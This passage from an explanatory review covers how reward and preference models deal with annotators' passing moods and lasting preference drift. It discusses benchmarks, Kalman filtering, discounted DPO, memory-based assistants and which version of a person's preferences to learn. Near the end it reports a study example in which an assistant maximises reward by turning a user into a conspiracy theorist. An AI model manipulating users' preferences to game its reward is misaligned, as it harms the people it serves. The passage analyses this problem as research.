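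Employing more annotators wouldn't remove a shared shift, because fδ stays the same however many people take part. Working under similar conditions can also correlate annotators' labels, which makes the average less precise than it would be with the same number of independent annotators. For groups of n people with a within-group label correlation of ρ, the effective number of annotators is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 48. Removing the correlation would improve the precision but leave the mean shift unchanged.

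Giving each annotator a separate z doesn't help if everyone labels under the same conditions. Each estimate of z then includes the shift those conditions cause, and the shift looks like a shared preference. Annotators would also agree with one another, so the usual agreement checks wouldn't detect the problem.

Timestamps and annotator identities would allow a better check. If the hypothesis is right, an annotator's preference for validating answers should rise after they have seen many distressing prompts. Researchers would need to compare similar pairs, because people may reasonably want more reassurance in answers about distressing subjects. They would also need to allow for changes in the guidelines. If preferences stayed stable under those controls, the hypothesis would be weaker.

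### Assistants that keep an outdated preference

*HorizonBench* tests how language models handle a lasting change in a user's preferences. The models read the user's conversation history and have no explicit z, but like a latent-variable model, they must work out what the user wants now. Real conversations rarely show when a preference changed, so the researchers simulated users whose preferences they controlled.

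Each simulated user has a set of linked preferences and six months of conversations, about 4,300 turns on average. The user occasionally goes through a life event, such as becoming a chief executive, and each event has a 0.15 probability of changing preferences. When it does, two to five linked preferences move to clearly different values, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preferences. In one example, a user who liked philosophical discussion through questions comes to prefer direct advice after a promotion. Later conversations don't always show the new preference.

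The 15% figure comes from the 13-week study of real people. Of the 470 planned events that took place or were under way, 17.5% counted as changing preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). Noise could account for part of this, but the benchmark doesn't depend on the exact rate, because it tests whether a model detects a change after it happens.

The test has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. Each question offers five responses suited to different preferences, and only one matches the user's current preference. If the preference has changed, one of the four wrong options matches the old one. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, 25% of them would be the outdated one.

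All 25 models in the main test exceeded this baseline, 23 of them by a statistically significant margin. On average they chose the outdated option in 29.2% of their wrong answers, and the highest rate was 37.8%. If some errors came from relying on the old preference and the rest were spread evenly across the wrong options, that reliance would explain only about 6% of the errors on average, and about 17% for the worst model. Accuracy was also 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones.

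Models also scored low on questions about preferences that had not changed, so the questions are hard for reasons other than change. The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the history, which removed those where common sense pointed to the right answer.

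On a subset of the test's questions, the rate of outdated choices rose from 38.2% to 58.8% when the conversations were rewritten so that users only hinted at their preferences. It also rose, to 49.7%, when users stated their preferences more explicitly, perhaps because this made the old preference as prominent as the new one.

A further experiment suggests that models have trouble inferring a changed preference even when they are given the relevant conversations. For 200 questions, the researchers gave two newer models only the conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later signs of the new preference. GPT-6 Astra answered 27.0% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the whole history. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively. Methods that search the history for relevant passages did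 not help either, because a conversation about a promotion, for example, doesn't mention how the user likes advice to be presented.

The right answer also depends on the researchers' view of how an event changes people. For example, someone who becomes a chief executive won't necessarily start to prefer direct advice. When three people read the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference for 86.7% of 60 questions. So most of the changes are reasonable to infer, but some errors may come from events that don't clearly imply the intended change.

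A fixed-latent reward model would have more trouble with these users than a language model does, because the language model can read about the promotion and the reward model has only the labels.

### When the errors average out

Defenders of fixed-latent models can reply that temporary states matter little over a long project. If Ines gives the same number of labels in each of S sessions, the states add 0.5w²/S to the mean squared error in the Gaussian example. With 20 labels, this added error falls from 0.35 for one session to 0.09 for four and 0.02 for twenty. The fixed-latent estimate from four sessions is almost as accurate as the best possible one, and its main fault is that its reported variance is 0.17 when the true value is 0.25. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk agree that independent states centred on a stable preference behave like extra label noise.

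This reply is right only if the labels are spread fairly evenly across sessions and the sessions are far enough apart for the states to be independent. One session of 100 labels plus ten sessions of 10 would average out the states no better than 3.6 equal sessions. The states in two sessions on either side of lunch may not be independent.

The states must also average to zero across the situations where Ines labels. If she always labels at the end of a tiring day, the model will learn her end-of-day preferences, however many sessions she completes. Averaging can't remove a shift that all annotators share or restore the reward difference that shrank from 1.4 to 1.14. Averaging also makes the error from drift worse.

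Some evidence suggests that people's broad preferences about AI last. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants agreed that their description of how an AI should behave, written almost two years earlier, still reflected their preferences, even though the share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. However, 47% edited the description when given the chance, mostly in small ways. Because these descriptions are general, they are stronger evidence that the variable has a stable usual value than that it doesn't shift temporarily between sessions.

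The reply is therefore strongest for a paid annotator who works on many separate days. It is weakest for a new user whose assistant infers z from a few labels in their first conversation, because with only one session, the effect of the user's state that day cannot average out.

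## How can a reward model let the variable change?

If every label could have its own unrelated z, one label would not help predict the next, and the model could learn nothing about the person. Engineers who let z change therefore need to limit how it changes. They can let it vary around a usual value, let that usual value move in small steps, give old labels less weight, or let a user's corrections replace what the system has stored.

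### A usual value with departures around it

Economists who study choices between products or travel routes already have a model of tastes that vary around a usual value. In a mixed logit model, each person has weights on the qualities of the options, and the weights typically follow a normal distribution across the population. Hess and Train (2011), in *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models*, studied a version in which the weights also vary within each person. Krueger and colleagues write it as

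$$\beta_{nt} = \mu_n + \gamma_{nt}, \qquad \mu_n \sim N(\zeta, \Sigma_B), \qquad \gamma_{nt} \sim N(0, \Sigma_W)$$

Here β is the set of weights that person n uses for choice t, μ is the person's usual weights, and γ is the difference between the two. ζ is the population average, Σ_B is the spread between people, and Σ_W is the spread within a person. Latent state–trait theory makes the same split, except that here a new γ is drawn for every choice rather than every session.

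A departure that lasts for one choice affects only one label, so it looks very much like choice noise. The main difference is that a change in weights matters more when the options differ a lot. For reward models, it makes more sense to draw one departure per session. If m is the annotator's usual value and u the session state, the probability of all their labels becomes

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_N) = \int p(m)\,\prod_{s=1}^{S}\left[\int p(u_s)\prod_{n\in s} p(y_n \mid A_n,B_n,\,m+u_s)\;du_s\right]dm$$

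The inner integral integrates over the state shared by the labels in one session, and the outer one integrates over what all the sessions have in common. To fit this model, engineers need to know who gave each label and in which session. They also need several sessions from at least some annotators, with several labels in each.

Krueger and colleagues tested whether the within-person part improves predictions, using simulated people who each made 8 or 16 choices among five options. A third of the variance in the weights was within people. Including the within-person part improved predictions for new people. With 1,000 people and 16 choices each, it cut the average error in the predicted choice probabilities from 0.43% to 0.27% in one of the two scenarios. It made no difference for people already in the data, where the error was about 2.9% either way.

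They explain this by noting that such models pull each person's estimated weights towards the population average. A simpler reason is that the departure for the next choice is new and averages zero, so knowing that departures happen doesn't help to predict its direction. A state that lasts for a session is more useful. In the earlier Gaussian example, the session state has a variance of 0.5 and the noise in one label has a variance of 4. If the assistant already knows Ines's usual value, eight labels halve the variance of its estimate of today's state. It can use that estimate until the session ends and should then go back to her usual value.

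Estimating the within-person spread takes a lot of data. Hess and Train warn that these models can recover the wrong pattern of variation, especially within people, and need larger samples than researchers commonly assume. In Krueger and colleagues' smallest simulation, with 250 people and 8 choices each, a standard method's typical error was 0.22 for the within-person variances and covariances and 0.12 for the between-person ones. Their variational method reduced the within-person error to 0.07. It approximates the unknown distributions much as the encoder in Variational Preference Learning does.

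Mixed logit has already reached language models, but in a form that leaves out the person. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, multiply each reward difference by a random strength b, much like the earlier κ for how carefully someone answers, and average over its distribution:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[\sigma\big(b\,[r(A)-r(B)]\big)\big]$$

The method draws a separate strength b for each comparison, so it needs no annotator identities or dates. It improved one small model's aggregate performance by 11.2 points. But because b is always positive, Ines's probability of picking the short answer about Paris can't fall below 0.50. The method can represent careful and careless labelling, but not a day on which she prefers the long answer.

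### A usual value that moves

The simplest model of drift is a random walk, in which the usual value takes a small random step between sessions:

$$m_s = m_{s-1} + \omega_s, \qquad \bar x_s = m_s + e_s$$

The step ω has variance q. The session's average label, x̄, measures m with error variance R, which comes from both the session state and the noise in the labels. With a state variance of 0.5 and a label variance of 4, a session of about 13 labels gives R = 0.5 + 4/13 ≈ 0.8.

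The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity, updates the estimate after each session:

$$\hat m_s = \hat m_{s-1} + K_s\,(\bar x_s - \hat m_{s-1}), \qquad K_s = \frac{P_{s-1}+q}{P_{s-1}+q+R}, \qquad P_s = (1-K_s)(P_{s-1}+q)$$

P is the variance of the estimate, and K is the weight on the new session. Each update reduces P, and each step of drift adds q back. If q is 0.1 and R is 0.8, the two effects balance when P is 0.24 and K is 0.30. From then on, every new session gets a weight of about 0.30 and multiplies the weight of each earlier session by about 0.70.

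A fixed-latent model is the special case where q is zero. If annotators' usual values have a variance of 1, its weight on session s is 1/(s + 0.8), which is 0.56 for the first session, 0.09 for the tenth and 0.02 for the fiftieth. Because this weight tends to zero, the model is slow to follow drift.

Suppose Ines's value is 1 for ten sessions and then changes permanently to −1. On average, the filter's estimate falls to 0.40 after one more session and to about zero after two. The fixed-latent estimate is still 0.76 after one session and reaches zero only after ten.

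This speed has a cost if Ines never changes. The table gives the mean squared error of each estimate about her current value.

| Actual drift variance per session | Method | After 10 sessions | After 50 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed-latent | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0 | Kalman filter with q = 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | Fixed-latent | 0.39 | 1.66 |
| 0.1 | Kalman filter with q = 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

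The filter's error never falls below 0.14 for an annotator whose preferences stay the same, because the filter keeps reducing the weight of old sessions that are still valid. The fixed-latent model's error grows without limit when the annotator's preferences change.

The value of q therefore matters, but nobody has measured it for annotators. A value of 0.1 is probably high, because it implies that over ten sessions a typical person moves about as far as people differ from one another at the start. The small rise in prediction errors in the kidney study suggests much less movement. The filter also assumes that session states are independent, so if Ines labels twice in one tiring afternoon, it will treat part of the state those sessions share as drift. Because real labels are choices rather than normally distributed readings, the software would have to approximate these updates, but it would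 balance old and new sessions in the same way.

Some systems track a moving preference without estimating any variances. *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) describes a system that summarises product reviews and gives each user weights on aspects such as quality or ease of use. The user scores each summary. If the score is above a baseline from the user's past scores, the system raises the weights on the aspects that the summary emphasised, and if it is below, the system lowers them. Roy, Capponi and Goyal measure drift by adding up the absolute changes in the weights from one round to the next. If Ines's weights on brevity and detail went from 0.85 and 0.15 to 0.40 and 0.60, her drift would be 0.90.

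This method needs only one number per interaction, but a change in leniency can distort its updates. If Ines is in a generous mood and scores everything high, the system will strengthen whatever aspects it showed her that day. Asking her to compare two summaries instead would avoid the problem. Roy and colleagues tested the updating with simulated feedback, so their results don't show how often the problem would occur.

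### Less weight for old labels

An engineer can also leave the model as it is and change how much each label counts. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model. DPO treats the chatbot's own probabilities as a reward. With π, π_ref and λ again standing for the chatbot, the reference policy and the strength of the penalty, the implied reward is, up to a constant that cancels in comparisons,

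$$\hat r(y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The non-stationary version multiplies each label's loss by a discount:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r(a_i)-\hat r(b_i)\big)$$

The annotator chose response a over response b at time t, and T is the present. With γ at 0.95, a label loses half its weight every 13.5 time steps. With γ at 1, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. The only extra data the method needs is the date of each label. The method is closely related to the Kalman filter, whose discount converges to 0.70 per session in the example above.

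Son and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simple class of chatbot models. Let θ_t be the d parameters that would be best for the preferences at time t, and suppose that their total movement has a limit B_T:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rVert_2 \le B_T$$

If γ is 1 − √(B_T/(dT)), the expected reward that the trained model loses, compared with the best one for current preferences, is at most of the order of

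$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

where n is the number of labels, leaving out logarithmic factors. The preferences can move suddenly or gradually, as long as the total stays within the limit. For a single change of fixed size, more labels lower the bound, though slowly, since halving it takes sixteen times as many. But if preferences keep moving at a steady rate, B_T grows in proportion to n and the bound rises. More labels improve the guarantee only if the total drift grows more slowly than the square root of their number. An engineer also has to know B_T in advance to choose γ.

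All the drift in the experiments is simulated. In one experiment, Son and colleagues labelled 10,000 pairs of responses, using one existing reward model for the older pairs and another for the newer ones. In others, they moved gradually from one country's survey answers to another's, or switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. When the change was recent and affected most of the labels, discounting raised accuracy on current preferences by up to 20 percentage points. In the country data, it gave over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Writing the date into the prompt so that the language model could learn the change made little difference.

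Discounting also matched ordinary DPO when preferences didn't change, so it seems a safe choice, but in the helpfulness and safety experiments the researchers set γ with a formula that uses the date of the change, which an engineer wouldn't know. The change was also the same for everyone in the data, and when some annotators change and others don't, a shared discount fits neither group well.

Suppose Tomas gives the same number of labels at each of 100 time steps and his preferences never change. With γ at 0.95, the discounted estimate of his z is only as precise as an equally weighted estimate from 39 steps, so discounting in effect discards 61% of his labels. This loss is easy to miss in a pooled experiment, because 3,900 of 10,000 labels may still be plenty for one shared model. It matters much more for someone who has given only 20 labels. Discounting old labels less to suit Tomas would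 make the model slower to adapt if Ines's preferences had changed.

A shared discount on older labels can also make a change of staff look like a change in preferences. If Tomas replaces Ines and prefers longer answers than she did, the recent labels will favour longer answers even though neither annotator's preferences have changed. Following the recent labels may still be right for a chatbot that serves everyone, but the shift isn't evidence that any annotator's z has drifted.

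### Dated preferences in film ratings

Designers of recommendation systems met this problem much earlier. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009), Koren studied a large set of Netflix film ratings, in which people's tastes and rating habits changed over the years. Giving old ratings less weight made predictions worse, and the blog post *Time effects in recommendations* (2009) quotes the paper's finding that accuracy improved as this reduction became smaller. Koren told Communications of the ACM that recent ratings may reveal more about current tastes, but that simply giving old ones less weight is too crude.

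Koren's alternative keeps all the ratings and gives each user preferences that depend on the date. In place of one number for how much user u cares about quality k, the model has three terms:

$$p_{uk}(t) = p_{uk} + \alpha_{uk}\,\mathrm{dev}_u(t) + p_{ukt}$$

The first term is constant. The second is a gradual trend, in which dev measures how far date t is from the user's average rating date and α is the user's own rate of change. The third applies only to a single day. These terms correspond closely to a usual value, drift and a session state. An old rating still helps to estimate the constant term, even if the user's taste has since changed.

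The rate α also solves the problem of the shared discount, since it can be near zero for Tomas and large for Ines. But the model needs a long history for each user, with ratings on many dates. A day's term can improve predictions for other ratings from that day, but the model can't estimate it until the user has rated something that day. A reward model would have the same limit at the start of every session.

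Unlike the drift in the DPO experiments, the changes in these ratings came from real people. They weren't all changes in preference, since people in a household can share an account and some users may have become more generous. A rater's generosity doesn't affect comparisons, so a reward model might gain less from modelling change over time than Koren's model did.

### Notes that a user can correct

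Some newer assistants store preferences as written notes and change them during use. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, call their version PAHF. Before acting, the assistant looks up relevant notes and, if it finds none, asks the user. After acting, it accepts a correction. A language model summarises anything useful in the reply as a new note, N. If M is the set of stored notes and N* the stored note most similar to N, the update is

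$$M \leftarrow \begin{cases} \text{replace } N^{*} \text{ with a merger of } N^{*} \text{ and } N & \text{if their similarity exceeds a threshold}\\ M \cup \{N\} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In their example, a user called Kate asks for her favourite drink and tells the assistant that it is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and when the assistant brings Coke again, she says that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day she is sleepy again but now prefers coffee, and another correction updates the assistant's note. The second day's correction is especially useful because it gives the reason for her preference, which the assistant could not have learned from a choice between two drinks. The assistant can record tea as what Kate prefers when she is sleepy, and use that note whenever she is, without any change to her usual tastes.

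Liang and colleagues also analyse how many mistakes the assistant makes when preferences change K times. Without corrections, its expected mistakes grow in proportion to the number of tasks, because it doesn't detect that its notes are out of date. If it updates after its first mistake following each change, it makes at most about K mistakes on tasks where it has no other reason for doubt. The argument assumes that each correction reveals the right action and that preferences stay constant between changes, so it doesn't account for choice noise.

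To test the system, the researchers gave language models written descriptions of people to imitate. After a first round of learning, they replaced each description with a new one. The table gives the share of new tasks that the assistant got right using only its notes.

| Feedback during learning | Household tasks, before the change | Household tasks, after | Shopping, before | Shopping, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
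| None, and no notes | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Answers to questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, an assistant that only asked questions did worse after the change than one with no notes. Its old notes made it confident, so it stopped asking. In the shopping tasks, the same assistant did much better after the change than before, so outdated notes aren't always so harmful. Corrections mattered most in both settings, but the user has to put up with a wrong action before making one.

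A single correction can also turn a passing state into a stored preference. For example, Ines might complain about a short answer on Thursday, and the system might then rewrite her note about brevity. The simulated users had no unexplained moods, so the tests couldn't reveal this error.

Asking before overwriting a note would reduce the risk, and people seem to find it acceptable. Dey and colleagues showed annotators 500 conversations in which a user's preference was settled, uncertain or revised. Annotators chose a reply that simply acted on the preference 90.4% of the time when it was settled, but only 6.2% of the time after new evidence had contradicted it. Their other choices after a contradiction were spread fairly evenly among replies that adopted the new preference, checked whether the old one still held, asked for information or offered several options. Eight language models mainly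 acted on the old preference in 52% of their replies after a revision.

### Forgetting in one direction

A person who starts to want longer answers may still care just as much about accuracy. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, therefore propose a system that forgets selectively. The system chooses one of several responses for a user, then updates itself using the user's rating. A small neural network converts each user-response pair into a list of 128 numbers, g, and predicts the rating from g.

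The system also records how much experience it has with each kind of combination, in a matrix A that starts as the identity. Its uncertainty about a response is

$$A = I + \sum_t g_t g_t^{\top}, \qquad \text{uncertainty}(g) = \sqrt{g^{\top}A^{-1}g}$$

Every rating lowers the uncertainty for similar responses. In ordinary methods of this kind, it never rises again between retrainings, so after a change of preference the system remains confident in predictions that have become wrong. PEARL adds a second step. If the error in predicting rating r exceeds the user's recent average error, the software restores some uncertainty:

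$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\, g g^{\top}$$

Suppose g has two numbers, one for brevity and one for formality, each with an uncertainty of 0.10. If η is 0.01, a surprise of 0.8 about a response that differs only in brevity raises the uncertainty about brevity to 0.13 and leaves the uncertainty about formality at 0.10. Uniform discounting would raise both. Greater uncertainty makes the system more likely to try responses it would otherwise pass over, especially for users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly.

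For the main test, the researchers used real ratings from PRISM and simulated a change in preferences. After initial training, they inverted all the ratings of some users, so that these users' favourite responses became their least favourite. The table gives the average rating of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data.

| Share of users inverted | PEARL | Same system without restored uncertainty | Always picks the highest prediction | Never updates | Random choice |
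|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.681 | not reported | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

Updating of any kind made the largest difference. With half of the users inverted, models that updated scored 6 points higher than the model that never did, and restoring uncertainty added another 2.5 points at the end. Methods that forget everything at the same rate did worse. The best version that kept only a window of recent data scored 0.560, barely better than random choice.

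The advantage took time to appear. Over ten passes, the system processed the same conversations ten times, which wouldn't happen in ordinary use. On the first pass, always picking the highest prediction beat PEARL by 1.3 points when a quarter of the users were inverted. The difference wasn't significant with half inverted, and PEARL led only with three-quarters inverted, by 4.7 points.

The test also doesn't match the argument for selective forgetting, which is that a person's preferences change for some qualities and stay the same for the rest. An inverted user's preferences change for every quality at once, while other people's preferences stay constant. A closer test would invert the ratings for one quality, such as length, and check whether predictions about the other qualities stayed accurate.

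A surprising rating doesn't necessarily mean that the annotator's preference has changed. The running average gives 70% of its weight to the latest error, so it can react to a change after one interaction, but it reacts the same way to one careless rating. The method restored uncertainty after about 40% of interactions. A version that restored it after every interaction scored 0.637, compared with 0.641 when the error had to be surprising, so that condition contributed little.

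### Noise, forgetting and too few sessions

Of all these methods, only Koren's was tested on changes that people went through themselves.

| Method | Data it needs for each person | Change in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Usual value with departures (Krueger and colleagues) | several choices, grouped by session for the session version | simulated people |
| Discounted labels (Son and colleagues) | a date for each label | switched between reward models or countries |
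| Dated preferences (Koren) | ratings on many dates | real film ratings |
| Corrected notes (Liang and colleagues) | replies in words | descriptions of simulated people replaced |
| Selective forgetting (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy) | a rating after each response | real users' ratings inverted |

The simulated changes were mostly large and permanent, and as with HorizonBench, the researchers knew when they happened. Such tests favour assistants that react quickly, and they rarely include a person who is in an unusual state for one day, when a quick reaction does harm. An assistant that responds strongly to Thursday's labels will serve Ines badly the following week and may take several sessions to recover. One that responds slowly avoids this but adapts late when her preferences really change, so no single update rate solves both problems.

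Distinguishing a session state from drift often takes more later sessions than a user will provide. Suppose an engineer compares the average of Ines's sessions before a possible change with the average of those after it. With the variances from the Gaussian example, the engineer needs the following number of sessions on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a lasting change at the 5% significance level.

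| Labels per session | Change of 2 | Change of 1 | Change of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 21 | 82 |
| 20 | 3 | 11 | 44 |
| 100 | 3 | 9 | 34 |

A change of 0.5 in the variable is substantial, at half the standard deviation between people. Even with 100 labels per session, detecting it would take 34 sessions before the change and 34 after it. No model could identify a change in someone who labelled in only one sitting, as most PRISM participants probably did.

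Engineers can still estimate how much people typically change by combining many annotators who have a few sessions each. Under the random walk, the average squared difference between one person's session averages, k sessions apart, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar x_{s+k}-\bar x_s)^2\big] = kq + 2R$$

The expected squared difference between an annotator's estimates from two sessions k apart is kq + 2R, where q is the drift variance per session and R is the error variance of each estimate. With q at 0.1 and R at 0.8, this is 1.7 for neighbouring sessions and 2.6 for sessions ten apart. When squared differences are plotted against k, the slope gives q and the intercept gives 2R. If the line is flat, there is no sign of drift, and a fixed usual value for each annotator, plus a temporary state for each session, is enough. If it rises, the engineer can start every annotator at the population's rate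 of drift and adjust the rate for those with long histories.

The Reddit TLDR workers may have given enough labels to try this, if the labels' dates are available. A fair comparison would fit a fixed-latent model and a changing-latent model to each worker's early sessions, then update both after each new session and score them on the next one.

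## Which version of an annotator's preferences should a model learn?

Suppose Leila trains an assistant to comment on her reports. Once a week for ten weeks, she compares pairs of comments and marks the better one in each pair. She prefers blunt feedback when rested and gentle feedback when tired, and over the ten weeks she comes to prefer brief comments to full ones. The first change reflects a session state and the second is drift, but an engineer who knows this must still decide what the assistant should learn from each.

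Suppose Leila picks the blunt comment with probability 0.80 when rested and 0.20 when tired, and that she is tired in weeks 3, 9 and 10. In week 1, her reward for a brief comment is 0.9 lower than her reward for a full one. It rises by 0.2 a week relative to the full comment's reward and is 0.9 higher by week 10, so her probability of picking the brief comment goes from 0.29 to 0.71.

### How the weighting of labels settles the question

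How an engineer weights Leila's labels determines which version of her preferences the model learns, even if the engineer never considers the question. If she gave the same large number of labels each week, the model would predict the following.

| What the model learns from | Probability of picking the blunt comment | Probability of picking the brief comment |
|---|---|---|
| All ten sessions equally (constant z) | 0.62 | 0.50 |
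| All ten, with each week's weight 0.7 times the next week's | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| The latest session only | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Her state and the date | 0.80 rested, 0.20 tired | 0.71 |

A constant z represents Leila's preferences averaged over all her labels, which show no preference about length. The average also depends on when she labels. If she gave twice as many labels in tired sessions, the 0.62 would fall to 0.52, although nothing about her would have changed.

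Giving old labels less weight, as Son and colleagues do, moves the estimate towards Leila's later preferences. That helps with length, but it also makes the model favour gentle comments, because she happened to be tired in the last two weeks.

### Five possible targets

The argument for learning Leila's latest preference is that she has to read the comments now. If ten weeks of feedback taught her that brief comments are more useful, her week 1 labels are out of date. But following the latest preference prevents people from committing themselves in advance. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order fast food, and it isn't obvious which instruction the assistant should follow.

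A long-run average is a sensible forecast, counts every session, and has some philosophical support. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite Pettigrew's view that someone whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. A constant z is a crude version of this that weights each self by its number of labels and gives future selves no weight. But an assistant that acted on the 0.62 would give Leila blunt comments every time, including on the days when she finds them hardest to take.

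Some people would rather have an assistant serve the preferences they hold after reflection. Kanwal and Tran propose a test of this kind, called reflective endorsement, in which a person looks back at the end of a period and judges whether they support what happened or would have preferred some readily available alternative. Leila might decide that gentle comments let too many mistakes through. But her answer depends on when she looks back and her state at the time. If she reflects only when rested, the preferences she has when tired are never counted. Serving a person's deepest ambition can also turn out badly for them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet but he would dislike the life once he had it.

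If a model learns preferences conditional on the present state, it can treat Leila's two tastes in feedback as one stable preference. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of a listener who wants calm music while working and a favourite singer while relaxing, and models this person as a different type of user in each session. This approach is difficult because the assistant has to detect the state and has fewer labels for each one. Some states also produce behaviour that the person doesn't endorse. Shirali's listener may listen to the singer for longer even at work, because the songs are distracting.

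The last option is to let Leila choose, with a setting such as "gentle when I'm tired". Her choice adds information that the labels lack, but it doesn't settle which Leila should choose, as Alice's case shows. Choosing also takes effort, especially when she can do it only through her behaviour. Shirali models a system that maximises the time people spend on it. If tempting content holds a user for ten minutes on average and useful content for four, the user has to decline the tempting content more than 60% of the time before the system will stop recommending it. Only users who plan far enough ahead find this worthwhile. A small deliberate signal, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to plan.

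It seems most defensible for Leila's own assistant to follow her current taste in length, adjust its tone to her state, and let her easily overrule both. If she were a paid annotator for a public chatbot, her own choice would carry less authority, because other people would receive the answers. The labels she gave while tired would be useful evidence of what tired readers want, unless the guidelines asked for something else.

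### Legitimate and arbitrary change

Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow legitimate changes in an annotator's preferences, such as a judgement that develops with experience and reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those due to fatigue or lapses of attention. The choice between learning the earlier preference, the later one, their average or none of these therefore depends on why the preference changed.

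Leila's new preference for brevity could be of either kind. She may have noticed that full comments are repetitive, or she may have stopped reading past the first line. Both explanations can produce the same choice probabilities every week. If they do, her labels are equally likely under each, and collecting more labels of the same sort can't show which is right.

The kidney study has the same ambiguity. Keswani and colleagues find participants who kept using many features just as hard to interpret as those who came to rely on fewer. If the participants who kept using many features were still forming their preferences, researchers should show them more cases and align the model with the view that emerges. If they meant to weigh every case in detail, the model should follow their current preferences and point out where their answers conflict.

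Repeated pairs can rule out simple inattention, but they can't show whether Leila has a good reason for her new taste. Similarly, Carroll and colleagues note that in their formal examples, a different story about the same numbers can make an influence that seemed objectionable look desirable. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people both for their reasons and what the model should aim at. Even one sentence from Leila would provide a kind of evidence that her labels don't.

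A state such as fatigue is a legitimate influence on a preference when the person in that state has to live with the result. For example, feedback on Leila's report is for Leila, and she may learn more from gentle comments when she is tired. But in kidney allocation fatigue is clearly arbitrary, because a patient's claim to a kidney doesn't depend on how tired the judge is.

### Whether to filter out inconsistent answers

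Ghafouri and colleagues propose excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, which is hard to dispute for ratings of a reply to "Hello". They would still train on inconsistent ratings that reflect genuine but unsettled views, which may become firmer with deliberation.

A filter based on retest agreement can't make this distinction. If Leila is tired in 30% of her sessions, her answers to the same blunt-or-gentle pair in two sessions will agree 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected from someone with no preference. The filter would probably remove her, even though her answers agree 68% of the time when she is in the same state. It would keep people who always want bluntness or always want gentleness, so a chatbot trained on the remaining labels would not learn that the right tone can depend on the reader's state.

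*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a paper on subjectivity in data annotation, makes a similar complaint about agreement between people. It argues that standard reliability measures reward projects for eliminating divergent annotators or labels, which silences minority views. Opinion polls have the same problem with unsettled views when they leave out the preferences of people who say they don't know where they stand. Berinsky's *Silent Voices* (2004) calls this "exclusion bias".

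Filtering can also favour people who don't change their minds. Abercrombie and colleagues mention #MeToo as an event that could shift the values of a whole population. A filter that compared labels from before and after such an event would keep the annotators whose views had stayed the same.

These objections are stronger against removing people than against removing single responses. Abercrombie and colleagues found that annotators were about equally consistent, so removing the least consistent few may help little, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering improves reward models. An engineer could reasonably drop a response when its content gives no basis for a preference. Before dropping a person, the engineer should check whether that person agrees with their own earlier labels more often when the two sessions took place under similar conditions.

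### When the assistant helped to cause the change

Suppose the assistant mostly offered brief comments from the start, and Leila grew used to them. The assistant would then have partly caused her latest preference. Rewarding it for satisfying that preference would also reward it for having changed what she prefers.

Carroll and colleagues study this problem with models in which a person's reward function can change and the AI can influence it. In one example, an assistant can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but once converted he rates each further one at +100. If we score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, the total is −100 after one step, zero after two and +100 after three, so converting him is the best policy for any horizon longer than two steps.

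Keeping to Bob's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy under that objective is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he changes his mind. This is called lock-in. Collecting new labels may not help, because Bob may just ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each.

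| Objective | Preferences used to judge each moment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | those the person has at that moment | it can pay to change the person |
| Final reward | those the person has at the end | objections along the way count for nothing |
| Initial reward | those the person has at the start | lock-in |
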